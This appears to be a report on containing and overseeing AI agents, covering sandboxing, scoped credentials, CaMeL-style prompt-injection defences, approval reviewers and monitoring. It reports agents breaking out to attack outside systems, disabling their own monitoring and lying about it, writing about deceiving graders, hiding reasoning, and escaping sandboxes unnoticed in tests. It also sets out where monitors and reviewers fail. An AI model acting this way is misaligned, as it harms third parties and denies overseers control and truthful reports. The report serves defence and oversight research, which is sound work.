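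A human attacker would download tools, so an agent that can't do so during a test may look less dangerous than it is. Testing offline can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate the risk to everyone else, even as it protects their own systems. AISI tries to compromise by using detailed network controls, which could, for example, let an agent download approved tools but not write to strangers.

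Isolation can also accidentally make a task impossible, as it did for the agent that attacked OpenAI's package service on May 8. Blocking internet access made harm harder to carry out but made the agent more likely to attempt it. Evaluators therefore need to check that a task can still be solved after they seal the sandbox.

Cached web access, in which an agent reads stored copies of pages, avoids part of this problem. It suits tasks whose sources can be collected in advance. It is less useful for questions about today's prices or news, and for open-ended research, where the agent will follow links to pages that nobody saved. If the cache fetches missing pages live, it becomes another service with an internet connection. On May 26, OpenAI's agents used the company's web cache to create a project on Hugging Face with login details they had found online. One agent then set up a relay there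 for further web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, but it now allows live fetching only case by case, and not for high-risk work.

Simulated websites need no live connection, so an evaluator can let an agent fill in forms or send messages without affecting anyone. But a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, so it may not reveal how an agent would treat a real maintainer or an exposed password.

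As agents become more capable, isolating them means giving up more useful work. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. It still concludes that agents are worth adopting if it can make the products safe enough.

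A company can often keep much of the benefit of network access by allowing only a short list of approved sites. If the office worker's assistant can reach only the websites of ten known suppliers, it can compare their prices and check their delivery times, but it can't find an eleventh supplier that charges less.

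## Permissions and approval of actions

Permissions control what an agent can do on the services its network limits let it reach. Suppose the office worker's company adds a second agent, which books business trips and pays for them. It has to read hotel websites written by strangers, use the worker's passport details and spend money. A list of approved sites can't make this agent safe, because it could do damage on the approved sites themselves.

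### A separate identity and a narrow task

The easiest way to set up the travel agent is to give it the worker's own password. The agent could then do everything the worker can, such as open personnel files, and the company's records would not show which of the two had acted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security staff, and Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* both recommend that each agent have its own identity instead. In OpenAI's scheme, the agent receives its authority in steps:

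1. When the worker asks for a trip to Lisbon, the system creates a *task token*, a digital pass that records who made the request, which agent is doing the work and what the task allows.
2. The agent's software exchanges the token for a credential that works only briefly, for one service and one kind of action, such as reserving a room.
3. The service checks the credential before it acts. The payment service also enforces the spending limit itself.
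4. The credentials expire when the task ends.

The agent's credentials stay outside the text that the model reads, so planted instructions can't get the model to reveal them. Anyone who steals one can use it only briefly and for a single purpose. If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent and also cancel its credentials, because they can still work after the agent has stopped.

An agent with narrow credentials can still take actions that aren't part of its task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. A check on the payee and the amount would allow the renewal, so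 the company needs a separate approval step for new commitments.

The same care applies when one agent hands work to another. Let P be the set of actions the travel agent is allowed to take, and N the set that a subtask needs, such as finding a hotel. The agent that receives the subtask should get only

P′ = P ∩ N

which means the actions that belong to both sets. If every handover follows this rule, authority can shrink along a chain of agents but never grow. It grows if the hotel agent has standing access to the company's credit card, because the travel agent can then ask it for a payment that the travel agent couldn't make itself. Budgets also need a shared total. Two helpers that each inherit a €600 limit could otherwise spend €1,200 between them.

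### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Least privilege limits what a planted instruction can achieve, but planted text can still influence which of the permitted actions the agent takes. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), is meant to prevent this. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. To see how they would handle the travel agent's work, suppose the worker asks the agent to book the hotel that Maria recommends in her email, for three nights and at most €600.

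1. The *planner*, a language model, receives the worker's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: find Maria's email, get the hotel's name from it, look up the price, and book if the price is €600 or less. It never sees the email or the hotel's website.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program derives from the email keeps track of that origin.
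3. The *reader*, a second model without any tools, receives the email and returns one value, the name of the hotel. Planted text could make it return the wrong name, but can't add a step to the program.
4. A *policy*, also ordinary code, checks each tool call before the interpreter makes it. It examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. It might refuse to send a passport number to anyone but the booking service, or to pay into an account whose number came from an email.

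Separating the planner from the reader protects the choice of actions, and the policy protects the data that goes into them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how often each protection is needed in the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. There are 16 tasks, each combined with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so the separation alone usually defeats it. In the other 47, the plan already includes a call the attacker can use, such as a payment, and only a check on the data can stop the attack.

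The protection slows the system and prevents it from completing many ordinary tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary banking tasks. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a similar result for the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than lighter defences.

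Some tasks fail because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, and it guesses their format wrongly. Other tasks conflict with any strict policy, such as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill.

CaMeL also does not protect against mistakes in the plan. If the planner confuses two dates and writes a program that books the wrong week, no untrusted text is involved, and the interpreter will run the program as written.

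### Successors to CaMeL

Several designs from 2026 are meant to reduce these drawbacks or close gaps. In CaMeL, a policy may reject the last step of a long plan after the agent has already done the rest. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it starts. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about order, such as "no payment before approval" or "every provisional booking ends in payment or cancellation". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner, which tries again. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

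Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI, whose protections rest on computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. RANDORI is useful partly because its planner can make explicit exceptions, marking a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular purpose. Both successful attacks exploited such an exception. The user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data comes from can solve this, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file.

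Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the CaMeL design to these agents. The adapted design uses 1.88 times the usual number of tokens, and deceptive images on a page could still mislead the model reading the page about what is on it.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate, even if every agent uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, which the database agent and the coordinator both treated as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy is to pass instructions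 and data between agents separately, so that a receiving planner never sees text that came from a tool.

Across five models, attacks on such groups of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The researchers had set no policies, so these figures measure only the protection of the agents' plans. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so this fixed set of attacks can't show how much the design would help a strong model against an attacker who adapts.

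The loss in task success seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

### Simpler rules for the same agent

A company can apply some rules without rebuilding its agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

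- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes such as deleting a file.

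In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web (A) and holds the user's private information (B), so Meta restricts its actions and outside communication (C). A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, because an address it composed itself might carry private data to a stranger. An agent can also change its combination during a task. It could research hotels on the open web without any private data, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens the user's files.

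Meta presents the rule as a defence against the worst effects of prompt injection and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The rule allows an agent with only A and C to work unsupervised, but Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only those two properties to send the police a false witness statement.

Another approach sorts actions by risk instead of sorting agents. Kasneci and Kasneci propose running low-risk actions automatically, asking a person to confirm medium-risk actions, and verifying high-risk actions through an independent channel. The travel agent could search for hotels freely and ask the worker before making a refundable booking. For a non-refundable booking for 20 people, the finance department could check the price and payee with the hotel instead of relying on the agent's summary.

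The table applies each design to the travel agent, with illustrative entries.

| Design | How the agent books a trip | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It gets credentials for one trip, and the payment service enforces a €600 limit | It books the wrong dates for €500 |
| CaMeL | The worker's request fixes the steps, and web pages supply only names and prices | A hotel's false description wins the booking |
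| Rule of Two | It reads websites and holds passport details, so a person confirms each booking | The worker confirms without reading |
| Approval tiers | It searches alone, asks before small bookings and needs the finance department for large ones | It splits a large booking into several small ones |

The designs work well together because they fail in different ways. A limit on total spending would catch the split booking, and a confirmation screen with the dates in large type might catch the wrong week. But three of the four rely on a person to confirm a booking or set the limits, and people are poor at approving actions one by one.

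### How people approve

The best measurements come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 to explain why Claude Code would stop asking users for approval by default. Users had been approving 97% of requests, which doesn't prove they were careless, since most requests are harmless. But when users were shown a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully or have stronger opinions about them.

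Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

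The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check beats human review. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain why the testers did worse as a session went on, since the stakes were the same at the start.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the protection off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules would let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority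 of users let the coding agent Codex run any command that began with the word "python".

These findings suggest that the travel agent should ask for one confirmation of the complete itinerary, with the total price, rather than separate approval for every search and form. They also imply that a company shouldn't count a person's approval as strong protection if that person has already clicked "approve" 50 times that day.

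### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews actions in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules apply first, so the reviewing model cannot allow an action that the user has forbidden, according to Anthropic's settings guide. The reviewing model, a classifier, then blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

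OpenAI's reviewer examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

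The reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, which has an incentive to treat a refusal as another obstacle to get around. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact request but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

The published error rates vary enormously with the test.

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
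| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 142 unsafe actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
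| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The first two results date from March 2026, and the sample sizes come from the blog gu-log (2026). With only 52 cases, a miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. In the same evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 0.9% of requests that users had approved. Its score for prompt injection excludes attacks that delete or tamper with data. With those included, the reviewer missed 9.8% of attacks, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the missed cases too minor to block.

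The figure of 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich wrote 128 versions of four routine jobs, such as cancelling jobs on a server or clearing out old files. Each version made the user's aim clear but left it unclear how far the agent should go. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. An important reason for the misses was that the agent could do damage through file edits, which auto mode didn't review.

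That test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and deliberately hard cases, so its result isn't a rate for everyday work. But ambiguous requests are common, and they are the ordinary instructions that most often lead agents to do harm. Together, the results suggest that reviewers are good at recognising an action that looks dangerous by itself but much worse at judging whether a plausible action goes beyond what the user meant. In the travel agent's case, a reviewer should easily catch an attempt to send a passport number to a stranger, but it may well approve a €590 room when the worker had expected to pay €200.

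Requiring a person's approval as well as the reviewer's may help less than expected. In the study of testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. A person might do better if shown only the few requests the reviewer is unsure about, but the study didn't test this.

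Evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

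Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers misled auto-review into approving actions it should have denied, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its guide for security staff, OpenAI says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

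### Writing the scope down

A reviewer can't judge whether an action oversteps the task unless someone has stated what the task allows. Anthropic asks organisations that test its models' hacking skills to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It asks them to phrase each boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. A claim that turns out to be false gives the agent no guidance.

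The travel agent's instructions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose they say "The company card can't be charged more than €600", but somebody has since raised the card's limit. An agent that finds a €700 room and sees the payment service accept the price may conclude that the company now allows it. The instruction "Do not spend more than €600, and ask if no suitable room costs less" stays valid whatever the card's limit is, and it gives the agent a permitted way to proceed when it can't complete the task.

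Clear limits sharply reduced overstepping in the tests of Claude Code and in Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7, but a written limit can't block an action. The model can misread the limit, planted text can contradict it, and the limit's influence can fade within a few turns.

OpenAI's guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and describes a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The project's files contain instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may comply, but the project's settings reject both changes, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not deploy it. A spending limit should likewise be set both in the agent's instructions and at the payment service. When an agent is booking a room, the limit in its instructions leads it to look for a cheaper one, and the limit at the payment service blocks a €700 charge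 that is over the limit, even if the agent has decided that the room is worth it.

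## Monitoring, incident reports and outside review

A payment service can block a €700 charge, but it can't detect whether the agent has booked the wrong week. To catch errors and misconduct that no fixed limit covers, a company has to watch what its agents do and be ready to step in. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the risk product, monitoring lowers the chance that nothing stops a harmful action, but only if the alarm comes in time and somebody acts on it.

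### What a monitor can watch

Suppose a planted instruction leads the office worker's email assistant to send the confidential price list to a stranger. The company could look for signs of this in the assistant's tool calls, its network traffic or its chain of thought. The entries below are illustrative.

| Record | What it would show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The recipient and the attached price list | The reason for sending it, and anything done by a program the agent has started |
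| Network traffic | A connection to an unfamiliar mail server | The contents, if encrypted, and harm done at approved destinations |
| Chain of thought | The model's decision to follow the planted instruction | Anything the model doesn't write down |

Tool calls are the most direct record of what an agent does, because the harness receives each request before carrying it out. A firewall outside the agent's machine can keep traffic logs, so these logs don't depend on anything the model writes.

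Ordinary security tools can also catch agents that nobody suspected. In one of UK AISI's cyber tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. UK AISI found that the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing.

The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) says that written reasoning may make problems such as cheating easier to detect. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. But models don't write down everything that influences them, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

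Training can make this record less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding models this way, but found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the software behind them.

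### Before an action or afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it runs, raise an alarm while the agent keeps working, or review the transcript later. Only the first method can stop a single harmful email from being sent, but it delays every action it checks, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A later review comes too late to stop the email, but it can use a slower, more careful model and consider the whole run, including harmless-looking steps that add up to something harmful.

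An alarm that doesn't block the action prevents harm only if

D + N + R < H

where D is the time the monitor takes to notice a problem, N the time it takes to notify a person, R the time that person takes to decide and stop the agent, and H the time between the first suspicious action and the harm. For a misaddressed email, H is about a second. For the intrusion into Hugging Face it was about three days, counting from the agents' return to the internet early on July 8 to the moment they first made the company's servers reveal confidential data. Even a slow alarm would have been fast enough if it had led someone to stop the run.

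Before that summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a test, and to tell the monitor what the test allows.

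UK AISI had no live monitoring designed for its July test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made, including live monitoring, before it resumed most of its evaluations around October 1.

Blocking actions requires more care during training than during a test. If the model also loses reward when an action is blocked, training may teach it to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic therefore uses a modified version of its classifier in training. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments had not yet received an updated version.

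### Rules, models and people

The simplest monitor is a rule, such as an alert whenever an agent contacts an address that isn't on a list. Rules are fast and consistent and take little compute, but they detect only what somebody anticipated. Another AI model can read a transcript and judge whether the agent's behaviour makes sense for its task. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one advanced model monitor another in this way. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading for the METR investigators.

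People usually know more about the context than a model does and have the authority to stop a run, but they are slow and there are too few of them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones and human reviewers decided what to do. The reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

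At OpenAI, too, the response failed on June 27 even though the monitoring worked. Staff traced the alarm to the hacking test that had set it off, but let the test continue.

### The arithmetic of rare incidents

Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

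If Anthropic had instead used a single monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, it would have had about 481,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, human reviewers would have needed about 40,000 hours to dismiss them, roughly a year's work for 20 people.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, so even if the monitor caught all of them, only about one alarm in 69,000 would be real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

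πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of transcripts that contain an incident, r the share of incidents that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. For half of the alarms to be real with seven bad runs in 481 million, f would have to be about one in 69 million. No test on a few thousand examples could establish a rate that low.

The two stages make the problem more manageable. At the same 0.1% rate, the second stage would produce about 9,200 false alarms, which one person could check in about five months. But the other 98% of transcripts never reached the second stage. A filter for signs of internet access suits a search for break-ins at other companies, but it would discard a run in which an agent deleted its user's files without going online.

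The result is also weaker evidence about missed incidents than its size suggests. Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it started the wider search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about once in 16 tries. The company's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

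AISI faced the same uncertainty when it counted how often models cheated in its evaluations. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still have missed some cheating, so AISI reports its results as lower bounds.

False alarms also accumulate within a run. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls in Anthropic's evaluation. If those errors were independent, a harmless run of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, and a run of 500 actions an 87% chance. A wrong block matters much more when one flag ends the session, as with Anthropic's cyber classifiers, than when the agent can find another way to do its work. Anthropic uses neither system in hacking tests because they would flag too much of what the tests require.

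### Replaying the incidents of 2026

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of three of its four incidents to see which would have raised an alarm. It left out the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. The percentages are shares of the agent's turns or actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
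| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads the chain of thought | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

The live blocking monitor is the classifier that Anthropic built after the incidents. The company reports that the classifier reliably catches this kind of behaviour but gives no rate. It should do best on those incidents, since they prompted its design.

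The instructions alone would have set off the cyber classifiers, so Anthropic ran a separate check that hid the instructions and showed the classifiers only the agents' actions. The figures in the table come from that check. It is a better test of whether the classifiers would catch an agent that starts with an innocent task, but these agents were still hacking, which is what the classifiers are meant to detect.

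Auto mode lets an agent continue after a block, so its effect depends on what the agent does next. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company after auto mode blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped it eventually, but hasn't tested this enough to say how often. The figure for the internal research model may be low because auto mode's instructions allow normal capture-the-flag activity, and this run looked unusually like a capture-the-flag exercise.

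The offline monitor, an Opus 4.8 model with special instructions followed by a second filter, is meant to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness. It did worst in the most serious case, the Mythos 5 incident, which it would probably have missed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions instead of about 1%. A model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which studied the British incident, also points out this danger.

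However, hiding the chain of thought from every monitor would not be a good remedy. The monitor caught the internal research model largely because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A company that can afford it could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and have someone review the cases where they disagree.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own incident. According to its technical report, its present monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In practice, security staff learned of the later activity from an alert on July 19, about eight days after the breach began. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in internal coding work and not in research. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations. OpenAI also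 tested its auto-review system on a set of runs from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

The companies that built both the agents and the monitors ran all these tests in hindsight, knowing which transcripts contained an incident and what had gone wrong. A replay also can't show how an agent would have behaved if a monitor had interrupted it early, and the published results don't include how many harmless research runs the same settings would have flagged. OpenAI's claim is plausible because its agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim is only about raising an alarm, and two earlier alarms, on June 27 and July 5, had not stopped the activity for good.

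### Models are becoming harder to monitor

A monitor that works on July's agents may work less well on their successors. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 interviews with experts, examines how oversight might deteriorate as models improve. It divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. Since then, the institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. On December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

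凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes one experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. As models become able to work out more without writing, their chains of thought reveal less to a monitor.

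In another experiment, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models would do this without being told to.

In a third experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their tool calls but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The newest model in the test, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught almost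 every escape that required the most complicated actions.

Developers report the same trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which describes "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face incident is therefore a weaker guide to the future, because the agents in that incident ran on older models that wrote more openly.

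Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

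Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower, at 43%, because the company measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examines a model's internal activity and counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test seems to have affected a specific choice. By that measure, the rate was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

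A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm if it behaves the same way regardless. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested but says almost nothing about how that awareness changes its behaviour, or even whether the behaviour gets better or worse. Without that information, a good test result could come from a model that is always careful or from one that is careful only when it thinks it is being tested. Monitoring everyday use can help distinguish the two, since it covers situations that no evaluator designed.

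AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Companies should therefore rely less on any single record. An agent that writes down little of its reasoning still has to make tool calls, and data leaving a sandbox still has to cross the network.

### From an alarm to a decision

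OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. For the most severe alarms, the system pages staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to a page.

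The second limit is the more important change because it requires staff to have a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. On June 27, staff saw no reason to stop the run. Under the new rule, they couldn't have justified continuing by dismissing the alarm as false, because the agents were using a forbidden channel.

If the process works, N and R together total at most an hour. The agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of machines, so an hour would have been short enough to prevent most of the intrusion. But the limits don't cover D, because the first 30 minutes begin when the monitor detects something, however long the activity has been going on.

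The rule also becomes disruptive if there are many false alarms. A team that has to pause work several times a night will want to raise the threshold or find quicker ways to dismiss alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this problem by sorting alarms by severity and deciding in advance who may pause an experiment, isolate a system or notify the people affected. OpenAI adopted the plan because new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

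Monitoring also has to work when agents interfere with it. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News reported in October 2026 on two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. 凤凰网科技 adds that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in such cases, and that METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with the record of its reasoning.

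### What outside reviewers have found

METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has also reviewed how developers monitor their agents and assess the risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment covered one month and depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

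METR has repeatedly found that a developer's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusions. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen material that Anthropic did not publish.

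Anthropic's next risk report, from August, is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR assessed the section on misaligned behaviour in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

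METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone therefore can't judge the monitoring properly. METR's reassurance is also temporary because it depends on the model's limited capability, which protects people only until a more capable model arrives, whereas good safeguards might continue to work.

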